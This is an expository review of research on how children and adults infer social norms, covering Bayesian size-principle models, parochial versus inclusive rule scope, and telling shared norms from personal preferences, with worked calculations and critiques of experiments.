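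This change can remove nearly all the effect. A parent might object to toys on the stairs however they got there, but mostly notice the moment when a child drops one. If 95 of every 100 objections concern dropping, each "no!" to a dropped toy favours the act-based rule by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, and twelve favour it by less than 2 to 1. If the objections were evenly split between dropping and leaving, twelve to dropped toys would favour it by 4,096 to 1. Some imbalance seems likely, because dropping a toy is sudden and sometimes noisy, whereas leaving one where it lies happens at no particular moment.

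A learner who watches everything the child does, not just the events that draw a reaction, can also learn from the parent's silences. For this learner, the "no!" after a dropped toy is equally probable under both rules, so it favours neither. Suppose, though, that the parent objects to one violation in five. Each time a child walks past a toy in view of the parent and hears nothing, the odds in favour of the act-based rule rise by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ten such silences raise them to about 9 to 1. This learner needs no assumption about sampling from the rule, but it must notice when the parent doesn't react and have some idea of how vigilant the parent is.

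The corpus recordings show that adults mostly comment on what children do, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the inference also depends on what the same adults would say if they were enforcing an outcome-based rule. Researchers could study households that have such a rule, for example that the garden gate must stay shut no matter who opened it, and count how often parents reprimand a child for walking past an open gate. Learners may also be unsure where their examples come from, and have to infer the sampling process along with the rule. The examples may also come from a teacher who deliberately chooses helpful ones.

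### Objections to *Rational Rules*

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols combines the size principle, overhypotheses and his account of liberty into a general theory that he says explains a key part of how people acquire morality. He argues that the learning procedures are not specific to morality, and that the resulting distinctions are rational because people infer them soundly from their evidence.

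Nativists object that the theory assumes much of what it should explain. A learner who compares an act-based rule with an outcome-based one must already have the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong, and must understand what a rule is. Nichols accepts that statistical learning selects among hypotheses built from these concepts and doesn't supply them. One reply is that children need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand people's behaviour in general, so assuming them doesn't imply a specifically moral faculty. Lopez goes further and grants that children probably have innate social and normative capacities, while denying that these are restricted to morality. This seems reasonable, but it makes the dispute narrower than the labels "nativist" and "empiricist" suggest. Neither the size principle nor an overhypothesis explains how a child gets from "Mum dislikes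 that" to the idea that it is not allowed.

Showing that children could learn a distinction statistically doesn't show that they do. Nativists usually claim that learning accounts are improbable given how children develop, rather than impossible, so demonstrating that a suitable learner could succeed doesn't refute them. What parents say and the experiments on rule learning make Nichols's account more plausible, but studies of adults learning artificial rules can't establish what happened in childhood.

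May is more sympathetic and mostly thinks the theory is incomplete. Nichols argues that children learn "respect your elders" because adults tell them, not in the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage. May replies that testimony and reinforcement probably work together. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions, and children find out over time that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

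May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The size principle can handle any one of these, since a single reprimand over the dishes rules out a purely act-based reading. But his examples cast some doubt on the premise behind Ayars and Nichols's overhypothesis, that most rules people learn are act-based. To test that premise, researchers would have to count the rules children encounter and decide whether "wash up after yourself" is one rule about dishes or part of a larger one about consideration.

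May also objects that the theory's evidence consists mainly of what parents or society call a violation, which may be a poor guide to what is right. He thinks adults often revise their moral views by noticing inconsistencies, for example when people who loved a gay son or daughter came to reject their earlier disapproval of other gay people. This objection matters for Nichols's claims about moral progress, but much less for a newcomer trying to learn a group's norms, because the newcomer wants to know exactly what the group treats as a violation.

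For modellers, the strongest objection concerns the complexity of the rules. Nativists want an explanation of self-defence, provocation, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue, and several of these require a person to compare what somebody did with what they could have done instead. Choosing between two nested rules is much simpler. A modeller could add such rules to the hypothesis space, but many of them would classify every example a child is likely to hear in the same way, and some would cover sets of cases that overlap without one containing the other. The size principle would then favour the rule that covers fewer cases, which may not be the rule the community follows.

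## Inferring whom a rule binds

A newcomer who infers that a cafeteria has a rule about returning trays may still not know whom it binds. It might apply to everyone, only the staff, or only visitors. A parochial norm binds the members of one group, while an inclusive norm binds everyone present. Most rules are parochial in this sense. Partington and colleagues give the example of a rule that only cashiers may take money from the till. They also give a more troubling case from anthropology, in which the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

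Psychologists disagree about how people learn rules that apply only to some people. Some think people automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group. Others think people infer a rule's scope statistically from the violations they see. Either process would let someone learn such a rule from one or two cases without being told whom it doesn't apply to.

### Group habits that become rules

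Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things such as eating different kinds of berries. Most children who heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry, and younger children were especially likely to say so. Nobody in the story had objected to anything, so the children inferred the rule from the regularity alone. Roberts and colleagues suggest that learning about a group's habit more or less automatically makes people disapprove of members who depart from it.

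The psychologists Chalik and Rhodes hold a broader version of this view, in which children assume that every norm applies only within some category. In three studies with 124 children aged three to nine, Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that children thought people were obliged not to harm members of their own group, whether or not a rule forbade it, but that harming an outsider was wrong because of explicit rules. Yeshiva University describes a later study by Chalik and Yarrow Dunham in which four- and five-year-olds who learned new moral rules assumed that the rules mattered most within a group.

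The usual evolutionary argument for this tendency is that people gained by coordinating with their own group, so selection favoured those who readily picked up its habits. But participants in the berry studies belong to neither group, so the studies test what people expect of groups in general, which could differ from what they expect of their own.

According to the literature summary in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds enforce moral rules on members of any group, but enforce conventional rules, such as how to play a game, only on members of their own. This finding and Rhodes and Chalik's concern different boundaries, although they seem to conflict. Rhodes and Chalik varied whether the victim belonged to the wrongdoer's group, whereas the enforcement finding concerns which group the wrongdoer belongs to. A rule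 can bind everyone and protect only some people, or the reverse. The Mbuti rule against theft protected only some people, so a model with a single variable for scope would represent it badly.

Inferring a norm from how common a behaviour is also seems not to be fully automatic. *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* reports that by age six, children's beliefs about norms followed how common a behaviour was, except when the behaviour was a personal preference. But the children did not consistently revise their earlier beliefs when they heard how common a behaviour was.

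### Four violations on an island

The statistical account applies the size principle to people instead of acts. When all the violations come from one group, they favour a parochial rule more strongly if the group is small. Endress and Ahmed (2022) make the related proposal that people might learn what other groups find acceptable using the same general mechanisms they use to learn language.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, tested this inference on 480 adults. Each adult saw a picture of an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three versions, Hibbles and Glerks lived together, and one group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the population. In a fourth, only one group lived there. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon, so 7 of 20 Glerks and 28 of 80 Hibbles did. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This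 is against the rule."

Participants next judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule. These included another member of the sampled group, a member of the other group, and a spiky purple visitor called a Zorg. Participants also stated the rule in their own words, then repeated the whole task with hats.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Applied rule to sampled group | Applied rule to other group | Applied rule to visitor | Stated an inclusive rule |
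|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| 100% | 83% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Adults extended the rule more often when the sampled group was larger. A tendency to turn group habits into rules can't explain this, because ribbons were equally common in both groups on every island. The result therefore supports the statistical account.

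The group account could still explain the effect if a small minority stands out more and this encourages people to think of its members as a group with its own rules. Partington and colleagues always showed four violations, and varying that number would help separate this explanation from the size principle. On the 50% island, the size principle with equal priors gives the inclusive rule a probability of 33% after one violation, 6% after four and 0.4% after eight. If the effect came only from how noticeable the minority is, the number of violations should matter much less.

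On the 20% island, adults were also more willing to apply the rule to a stranger than to the other residents. The statistical model has only two hypotheses, that the rule binds the sampled group and that it binds everyone, and neither makes the rule more likely to apply to a visitor than to a resident. In *When in Rome*, Partington and colleagues estimate the probability that the rule applies to the visitor by assuming that a parochial rule extends to the Zorg 5% of the time and an inclusive one up to 99% of the time. On the 20% island that gives at most 31%, compared with the 42% they observed. Some adults may have noticed that nobody commented on 28 Hibbles wearing ribbons, and concluded that Hibbles were exempt but a visitor would not be. The model can't learn such a rule because its hypothesis space doesn't include one.

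### Younger children apply the rule to everyone

Partington and colleagues (2023) repeated the 20% and 80% versions over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight. The table below leaves out trials on which a participant didn't apply the rule even to the sampled group. These were 22% of the children's trials and, together with a few other inconsistent patterns, 12% of the adults'. In the remaining cases, participants applied the rule to the sampled group and either the other group or the visitor, but not both.

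| Age | 20% island: sampled group only | 20% island: everyone | 80% island: sampled group only | 80% island: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 9% | 62% | 16% | 58% |
| 7–8 | 33% | 24% | 18% | 56% |
| Adults | 54% | 24% | 43% | 44% |

The seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group much as adults did. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone on both islands.

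The rules that children stated in their own words showed a partly different pattern. Of 100 interpretable answers about the 20% island, 45 were parochial ("Glerks cannot wear hats") and 48 were inclusive ("No hats allowed"). On the 80% island, 30 of 98 were parochial and 61 inclusive. Partington and colleagues conclude that even the younger children were sensitive to group size when they put the rule into words. But these counts combine all ages, and sensitivity increased with age, so the counts are weak evidence about five-year-olds. Another 42 answers were uninterpretable, and the children who could state a rule may have been those who understood the task best.

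A lack of statistical ability probably doesn't explain the younger children's judgments. In earlier work that Partington and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds watched someone take blue flowers from a box containing mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. To do this, the children had to notice that the choices would be unlikely if the person were picking at random. Perhaps young children regard preferences as personal but expect rules to be shared. They may also not have seen the Hibbles and Glerks as separate communities, since the two groups lived together and differed only in name and appearance.

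Alternatively, some of the younger children may simply have tended to say "against the rule" whatever the question. The children also judged islanders who weren't wearing the ribbon or hat, and a high rate of "against the rule" answers for those islanders would reveal this habit, but the scores in the table cover only the wearers.

In studies where children hear general statements such as "Hibbles eat red berries", the age trend reverses, and younger children are usually more parochial than older ones. One explanation is that a general statement suggests how members of a group are supposed to be, while a labelled violation draws attention to the act. If so, the group account could be roughly right about general statements but wrong about labelled violations.

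### The prior that would be needed

Suppose the sampled group makes up a share $s$ of the island's ribbon-wearers. With four violations, the size principle gives

$$\frac{P(\text{inclusive} \mid d)}{P(\text{parochial} \mid d)} = s^4 \times \frac{P(\text{inclusive})}{P(\text{parochial})}$$

On the 20% island, $s^4$ is 1/625, so a learner with equal priors ends with odds of 625 to 1 for the parochial rule and gives the inclusive rule a probability of about 0.002. The inclusive rule's probabilities on the other islands are 0.06, 0.29 and 0.50. Adults applied the rule to the other group far more often than these probabilities predict on every island, and so did children on the two islands they saw.

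Partington and colleagues explain the difference with an inclusive prior. People may have an overhypothesis that norms apply widely unless they learn otherwise. Some such prior is necessary because the size principle always favours the smallest rule that fits. On the 20% island, it would favour a rule that bound only the four marked Glerks over one that bound all seven Glerks in ribbons by $(7/4)^4$, or about 9 to 1, yet hardly anyone infers the narrower rule.

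Participants hold their prior before they see the violations, though, so it should be the same on every island. Treating the adults' rates as posterior probabilities lets us check this. On the 20% island, the rate of 28% gives posterior odds of 0.28/0.72, or 0.389. Dividing by $s^4$ gives prior odds of 0.389 × 625, or 243 to 1. The last column repeats the calculation with the four violations counted as one, dividing by $s$ instead of $s^4$.

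| Sampled group's share | Model, equal priors | Adults | Prior odds needed | Prior odds needed if four count as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% | 243 : 1 | 1.9 : 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 : 1 | 1.3 : 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2.3 : 1 | 1.2 : 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 2.3 : 1 | 2.3 : 1 |

No single prior fits all the islands. Prior odds of 2.3 to 1 would match the last two islands but predict that only 0.4% of adults on the 20% island apply the rule to the other group, when 28% did. Odds of 243 to 1 would match the 20% island but predict 99% on the 80% island, where the actual figure was 48%. Sampling error is too small to explain the mismatch. Even if the true rate on the 20% island were 20%, matching it would require prior odds of 156 to 1.

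Partington and colleagues also suggest that people might give extra weight to the inclusive rule after seeing that it fits the evidence. If this weight multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, it is mathematically equivalent to a prior and has the same problem.

For the children, the prior odds needed are 677 to 1 on the 20% island, where they applied the rule to the other group 52% of the time, and 3 to 1 on the 80% island, where they did so 55% of the time. This mismatch is even larger than the one for adults.

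### Why the examples seem to count for less

The final column of the table suggests that people draw much weaker conclusions from four violations than the model does. If the four violations are counted as one, the prior odds needed differ across the islands by a factor of only about two. This would make sense if participants thought the video's maker chose a group first and then picked four of its members. The choice of group would then be informative, but the three violations after the first would add nothing about scope.

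Adults' confidence ratings also fit a weaker reading of the evidence. On a seven-point scale, the ratings averaged 4.38 for the 20% island and 5.06 for the 100% island. The model with equal priors predicts near certainty for the 20% island and indecision for the 100% island. The ratings aren't decisive, because the 100% island has only one group and therefore a simpler rule to state, which could also raise confidence.

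Weak sampling can't be the whole explanation, because adults' answers varied with group size. A learner who suspected weak sampling would still infer too much from the observations on the 20% island. Giving strong sampling a one in ten chance reduces the factor of 625 only to about 63, and the prior odds needed then range from 25 to 1 on the 20% island to about 1 to 1 on the 80% island.

Guessing explains some of the gap, and the judgments about the sampled group give a rough estimate of how much. On the 20% island, 90% of adults correctly applied the rule to another member of that group. If everyone who understood the task did so and guessers were right half the time, 20% of the judgments were guesses. These guesses would account for 10 of the 28 percentage points for the other group. Without them, the rate is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, and the prior needed is 181 to 1. The same correction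 gives 8.7, 2.2 and 4.1 to 1 on the other islands, so most of the discrepancy remains.

The rates are also averages over many people, so they may not reflect any individual's posterior probability. Perhaps nobody on the 20% island had a posterior of 28%. If three in ten adults always answered inclusively, perhaps because they think rules apply to everyone, and the rest followed the model with equal priors, the average rates would be 30%, 34%, 50% and 65%. These are within about five percentage points of the real figures on every island. On this explanation, most people weigh the examples exactly as the model does, and the apparent discounting comes from averaging their answers with those of a minority who ignore group size.

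Each adult completed two tasks, which could help distinguish these explanations. If every adult on the 20% island had an independent 28% chance of giving an inclusive answer each time, about 8% would answer inclusively for both ribbons and hats. If instead a fixed 28% of adults were inclusive, nearly all of them would answer inclusively both times. Real answers would be harder to interpret, because the second set of violations came from the same group as the first and people may have carried over their earlier conclusion. A model with one average learner can't distinguish the explanations, and a fit to four averages isn't enough to show that the size principle describes individual people.

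### Deciding what counts as a bias

Much of the evidence for the group account comes from comparing children's answers with chance. In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that this comparison is unsuitable. They propose an "evidential standard", which compares the answers with what is most probable given everything the children saw and heard. Suppose two groups are the same size and children see four violations, all by members of one group. A Bayesian learner who starts with equal priors would put the probability that the rule is parochial at 94%. If 80% of children say it is parochial, they look biased towards parochial rules when compared with chance, which is 50%, but towards inclusive rules when compared with the Bayesian learner.

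The meta-analysis combined 40 effect sizes from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. It found no evidence that group-based factors lead children to infer narrower rules than their evidence supports. The results were consistent with children either drawing statistically appropriate conclusions or leaning towards inclusive rules.

The evidential standard is a better benchmark than chance, but it depends on the assumed strength of the evidence. If learners reasonably treat the four violations as a single observation, the Bayesian figure in the example falls from 94% to 67%, and the same children look parochial again. The island experiment shows that this uncertainty arises in practice. A general claim that children are "inclusively biased" is therefore less secure than the finding that they don't automatically confine new rules to one group.

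The results also don't rule out group bias outside the laboratory. Partington and colleagues accept that tribal loyalties could affect which evidence people seek out or encounter. Selective enforcement could also mislead a learner who has no such loyalties. If a cafeteria's staff reprimand only tourists for abandoning trays, a newcomer who treats tourists' share of abandoned trays as the relevant size would conclude that the rule binds only tourists. That conclusion might even be right about the rule in practice, since the staff hold nobody else to it.

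### Agreement as evidence of scope

Consensus, like violations, can be evidence of how widely a norm applies. Ayars and Nichols (2020) argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that consensus can be legitimate evidence that a moral claim is universally true, rather than true only relative to a culture or a person. They found in several experiments that participants were more inclined to treat a claim as universal if a vast majority agreed with it than if a bare majority did.

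An invented example shows why this can be rational. Suppose each of ten villages has a 90% chance of accepting a claim if it is universally true, and a 50% chance if its truth varies from village to village. If all ten accept it, the odds in favour of universal truth rise by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357. If only six accept it, the odds fall by a factor of about 18. The calculation assumes that the villages formed their views independently. If they all learned their morals from the same preacher, their agreement would provide little more evidence than one village's acceptance.

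When Ayars and Nichols's participants rejected universal truth, they tended towards a moderate relativism that still treats highly unusual positions as mistaken. A model with only two hypotheses, "true for everyone" and "true for whoever believes it", would therefore leave out a view that many people seem to hold.

Believing that a claim is universally true also differs from believing that a norm is inclusive. A household may require all visitors to take off their shoes without anyone thinking that wearing shoes is wrong everywhere. Consensus across many communities is evidence about universal truth, but a newcomer who wants to know whether a local rule binds guests would learn more from how people treat one guest who breaks it.

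Assuming at first that a rule applies broadly may still have practical advantages. In the simulations of *The meta-wisdom of crowds* (2021), populations inclined towards universalism settled coordination problems faster and earned higher total payoffs than populations inclined towards relativism. The universalist populations also entrenched inequalities and eliminated diversity. The simulations concern beliefs about moral truth, so they offer only an analogy for why a child might expect a rule about ribbons to apply to everyone on the island.

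## Telling a norm from a personal wish

In the island experiment, a voice told participants that wearing a ribbon was against the rule. A newcomer who watches a diner return a tray hears no such statement, so they can't tell whether the diner is following a rule or just likes tidy tables.

The difference matters because nobody else has to act on one diner's wish. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children picked the items they preferred, then heard somebody endorse other items, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. They gave up their own choice more often for a convention than for a preference, even when the speaker was another child. The speaker told these children whether it was a convention or a preference, but a newcomer who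 only watches has to infer it.

Tan and Ong propose that people do this by comparing individuals, because a wish belongs to one person while a norm is shared.

### Three returns by one diner or by three

Suppose a newcomer gives the norm of returning trays a probability of 0.5, and gives each diner a 0.3 chance of wanting to return their tray anyway. These figures are invented, as are the chances that a diner returns the tray:

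| | Diner wants to return it | Diner doesn't want to |
|---|---|---|
| Norm exists | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| No norm | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The newcomer can't see whether a diner has the wish, so they average over both cases. If the norm exists, a diner returns the tray with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.705. If there is no norm, the probability is 0.31. One return therefore favours the norm by about 2.3 to 1.

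| What the newcomer sees | Belief in the norm | Belief that the first diner wants to return trays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One return | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Three returns by the same diner | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One return by each of three diners | 0.92 | 0.43 |

If one diner returns a tray on three occasions, one lasting personal wish can explain all three returns, but if three diners each return a tray once, a newcomer who doubts the norm must assume that several strangers happened to have the same wish. Without the norm, the chance of three returns is about 15% when one diner makes them all and 3% when three diners make one each.

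The last column shows the opposite effect on beliefs about the first diner. After two other people return their trays, it seems less likely that the first diner particularly wanted to, because the norm now explains why the first diner returned theirs.

In symbols, let $D$ be the wish and $a$ an action. The probability of several actions by one person is

$$\sum_{D} P(D) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid D, N)$$

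and the probability of one action by each of several people is

$$\prod_{i} \sum_{D_i} P(D_i)\, P(a_i \mid D_i, N)$$

In the first formula, a single wish explains the whole series, while in the second each person has a separate wish. The difference grows with the number of observations. Ten returns by one diner raise belief in the norm to 0.85, but ten returns by ten diners favour it by about 3,700 to 1.

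### When people share a wish

That last figure holds only if the diners' wishes are independent. If they all dislike mess, or the cafeteria refunds a deposit on each tray, their wishes will tend to match. If their wishes match perfectly, three diners are no more informative than one diner seen three times, and belief in the norm stops at 0.73.

If the newcomer thinks there is even a one in ten chance that all the diners have the same wish, ten returns by ten diners favour the norm by only about 14 to 1. An observer should therefore be cautious about inferring a norm from unanimous behaviour when everyone has an obvious reason to want the same thing.

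Agreement is also weak evidence of a norm when the wish is common. Nobody who sees everyone in a cafeteria eating lunch concludes that eating it is compulsory. If nine diners in ten wanted to return their trays, seeing three different people do so would raise belief in the norm only to 0.66.

Adults' judgments partly fit this pattern. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants. Most participants rated behaviours before and after learning that 20% or 80% of the people in a story did them. Learning that a behaviour was common made participants think others approved of it more, and learning that it was uncommon made them think others approved of it less, though this second effect was smaller. Participants revised their beliefs less about personal preferences, such as wearing socks with sandals,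 than about matters of convention, such as talking in a library.

Participants also revised their beliefs less about harmful acts, such as stealing a colleague's lunch, but for a different reason, presumably that they already knew people disapprove. Everyone in these studies knew the behaviours beforehand, so the results show how people adjust beliefs about familiar norms.

The studies also can't show whether people weigh evidence as the model does. In some stories 4 out of 5 people behaved in the common way, and in others 16 out of 20 did. On the invented figures above, 4 returns out of 5 favour the norm by about 11 to 1, and 16 out of 20 favour it by about 17,000 to 1. But Deutchman and colleagues varied the numbers only to suit each story, so comparing the two sample sizes would also mean comparing different behaviours.

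### Three models of how a norm affects action

The cafeteria example assumes that a norm changes what people do without changing what they want. Tan and Ong compare this assumption with two alternatives. All three models describe how ordinary people think norms work, and Tan and Ong make no claim that any of them is the correct philosophical account. After one action, belief in the norm is

$$P(N \mid a) \propto P(N) \sum_{D} P(a \mid D, N)\, P(D \mid N)$$

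In the fully connected model, the norm affects both wishes and actions, so the formula does not change. The model allows for people who have come to want what the norm requires and for people who comply reluctantly.

The joint effect model treats wishes as independent of the norm, replacing $P(D \mid N)$ with $P(D)$. Tan and Ong compare the model to Kant's distinction between desire and duty.

In the desire mediation model, the norm affects actions only by changing desires, so $P(a \mid D)$ replaces $P(a \mid D, N)$. This matches Hume's view that only desires can move people to act.

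The models differ most clearly after a violation. Suppose an observer who is 90% sure of a norm against littering sees a pedestrian drop litter. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that people who want to litter do so 80% of the time and others do so 10% of the time. In the desire mediation model, the norm reduces the share of people who want to litter from 60% to 30%. In the joint effect model, it halves the rate of littering whether or not people want to litter. The fully connected model includes both effects.

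| Model | Belief in the norm after seeing litter dropped |
|---|---|
| Desire mediation | 0.84 |
| Joint effect | 0.82 |
| Fully connected | 0.73 |

If norms affect actions only by changing what people want, then once an observer concludes that the pedestrian wanted to drop the litter, the act gives no further evidence about the norm. In the fully connected model, the act is additional evidence against a norm, because a norm would have discouraged even someone who wanted to litter.

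### The tray and littering experiment

Tan and Ong recruited 200 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read two illustrated stories, one involving an obligation and the other a prohibition. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy watches.

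Tan and Ong used separate groups of participants to calibrate the models and to test them. Four groups supplied the models' probabilities by answering questions such as how likely the norm was, how likely Bailey was to want to return the tray if the norm existed, and how likely Bailey was to return it given some combination of wish and norm. A fifth group, of about 50 people per story, judged how likely the norm and the wishes were given what the characters did. Tan and Ong correlated this group's average judgments with each model's predictions. They also tested two reduced models, one with only wishes and one with only a norm.

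| Model | Tray | Littering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Wishes only | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

The calibration answers support the fully connected model more directly than the correlations do. In both stories, participants thought the characters' wishes depended on whether the norm existed, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought the norm would change behaviour even when the wish stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation.

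The same people answered with the norm present and with it absent, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Their answers also can't show that people think norms change wishes, because people might instead think norms arise where many already want the same thing. Either belief would make an observer expect more tidy-minded diners in a cafeteria with a tray norm.

### Why high correlations settle little

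In the tray story, the two models that fit best are contradicted by participants' own answers. The model without a norm fits as well as the fully connected one. Tan and Ong conclude that accurate inferences require both wishes and norms, but only the littering results support the need for norms.

The 0.944 for the wish-only model is also hard to interpret because Tan and Ong don't explain how they scored a model without a norm on questions about the norm. If they left those questions out, the figure covers fewer judgments than the other models' figures and isn't comparable with them.

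Each story provided only about eight average judgments. If these were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.944, and from about 0.30 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.828. These intervals are rough, since the judgments are related to one another and all the models were tested on the same ones. But they suggest that a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models means very little.

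A crude model can also correlate highly with people's judgments when those judgments fall into two clusters. Suppose people give judgments of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 after compliance or enforcement, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 after violations or silence. A model that predicted 1 for the first four and 0 for the rest would have a correlation of 0.96 with these judgments. In both stories, people's beliefs in norms and wishes rose after compliance or enforcement and fell otherwise, so getting those directions right would by itself have raised a model's correlation.

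Correlation also doesn't show whether a model's predictions are too high overall. If people answer 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a model predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation is perfect. The littering story separates the models better because Tan and Ong also compared the sizes of the judgments. After a violation, the desire mediation model's predicted belief in the norm was much too high, the joint effect model's was slightly less so, and the fully connected model's was closest to people's judgments. Tan and Ong suggest that the differences are clearer for littering because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want, so its direct restraining effect matters more.

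They attribute the odd tray results to differences between participants. Combining averages from different people can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose half the participants think that 90% of diners would return their trays if there were a norm and 30% if there were not, while the other half think the figures are 10% and 1%. If everyone starts at even odds that the norm exists, seeing one diner return a tray should raise their beliefs to 0.75 and 0.91, an average of 0.83. A model built from the averaged percentages predicts 0.76. Researchers could avoid this problem by calibrating and testing a model on the same individuals. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), which studies what observers infer about people eating together, partly does this by collecting each participant's judgment before and after the action and analysing the change.

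A more basic limitation is that the experiment barely tests the argument from sharedness. No participant saw several diners do the same thing. Each story has one person who might comply and one who might object, and an objection could suggest a norm by itself, depending on why the person objects. Participants combined evidence from these two people, but that doesn't show that three diners returning trays would convince them that a norm exists more than one diner returning a tray three times would.

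Compliance was particularly hard to study because the norms were familiar. Many participants were almost certain of the norm before anything happened, so their belief had little room to rise. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in an alien setting where participants have no idea what the norms are.

### Observers who misread each other

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. In *Social norms as an interactive process*, Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024) extend the experiment's approach in a simulation without human participants. They study pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others want, as when students think most of their peers enjoy heavy drinking but few do.

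Each population has 50 artificial agents in five groups that prefer different amounts of drink. How much an agent drinks depends partly on its own preference and partly on what it believes others prefer. Each agent infers other agents' preferences from how much they drink. In some populations, the agents assume that drinking reflects only the drinker's own preference, and in others they account for conformity.

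At medium and high levels of conformity, allowing for conformity made the agents' inferences less accurate, even though everyone in the simulation did conform. The agents came to believe that nearly everyone belonged to one group, though different agents settled on different groups. This happened because each agent assumed the others shared its own view of what was normal. It used that view both as its prior and to explain what others drank, so small early errors reinforced themselves.

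Tan and Ong's models avoid this difficulty because the norm either exists or doesn't, and the actor has no separate belief about it. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* avoid it too, because they assume that the others already know the norms. This assumption is reasonable when the diners in a cafeteria are regulars. But if the three diners are tourists copying one another, an observer who assumes they know the norms will count one person's guess as three pieces of evidence.

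### What children infer from agreement

Nobody seems to have run a version of the tray experiment with children either, but related studies suggest that young children also treat a wish as belonging to one person. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports that 13-month-olds generalise a person's preference to similar objects but not to other people.

Agreement between demonstrators can change what older children infer. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues showed preschoolers one or two demonstrators choosing objects. Children treated one demonstrator's choices as a personal preference. When two demonstrators chose the same way, children expected others of the demonstrators' kind to share the preference. They extended it to a different kind of agent only when the chosen objects were just 18% of those available, which made random picks unlikely.

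This is close to the first half of the argument from sharedness, since agreement led children to look beyond the individual for an explanation. But they inferred a shared preference, and a group can like the same toy without anyone being obliged to choose it. An observer needs a further reason to conclude that the shared cause is a norm.

The kind of action may help a learner tell a norm from a personal wish. In *Is it personal or is it social?*, Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed 420 US and Chinese preschoolers one person's actions and asked what a new person would do. Children generalised most when the actions concerned words for things and least when they concerned preferences, with object functions and game rules in between. A model of these children would therefore need a different prior for each kind of action, whereas Tan and Ong's models treat every wish as individual and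 every norm as shared.

Culture may also affect how readily children infer norms, which requires something like attributing an action to the situation rather than the person. *Culture, causal attributions, and development* compared Chinese and US children aged four and six who saw evidence that either a person or the situation was causing an action. Both groups responded to evidence that the person was the cause, but only the US children responded to evidence that the situation was.

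Haun et al. (2012) made almost exactly the comparison in the cafeteria example. Two-year-olds were more likely to copy an action that three individuals had each performed once than one that a single individual had performed three times. Chimpanzees showed the same preference, while orangutans did not. Copying what several others do can be useful even if no norm exists, so the result doesn't show that the children inferred one. To test whether they did, researchers could have a newcomer act differently after each demonstration and see whether the children object.

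## Inferring a rule from inefficient action

If a visitor walks the long way round a lawn to reach a park bench, the wish to sit there doesn't explain the detour. Observers generally expect people to act efficiently, so unnecessary effort suggests that something hidden, possibly a rule, made the easier option worse than it looked. A newcomer can therefore learn something from a single silent action, before seeing others do the same or hearing anyone object.

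### Going round the lawn

Suppose the bench is 4 steps from the park gate across the grass and 8 steps by a path, and a visitor takes the path. The observer initially assigns probability 0.05 to the park having a rule $N$ against walking on the grass. The observer assumes that each step lowers a visitor's utility by 1, that breaking the rule lowers it by 10, and that visitors choose routes by the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$.

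The observer first works out what a visitor would do without the rule. The two routes cost 4 and 8, so

$$P(\text{path} \mid \neg N) = \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.018$$

With the rule, crossing the grass costs 14 instead of 4, so

$$P(\text{path} \mid N) = \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-14}} \approx 0.998$$

The visitor's choice is therefore about 55 times more probable if the rule exists. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 55 gives about 2.9 to 1, or a belief of about 0.75 that the rule exists. Shorter detours are much weaker evidence.

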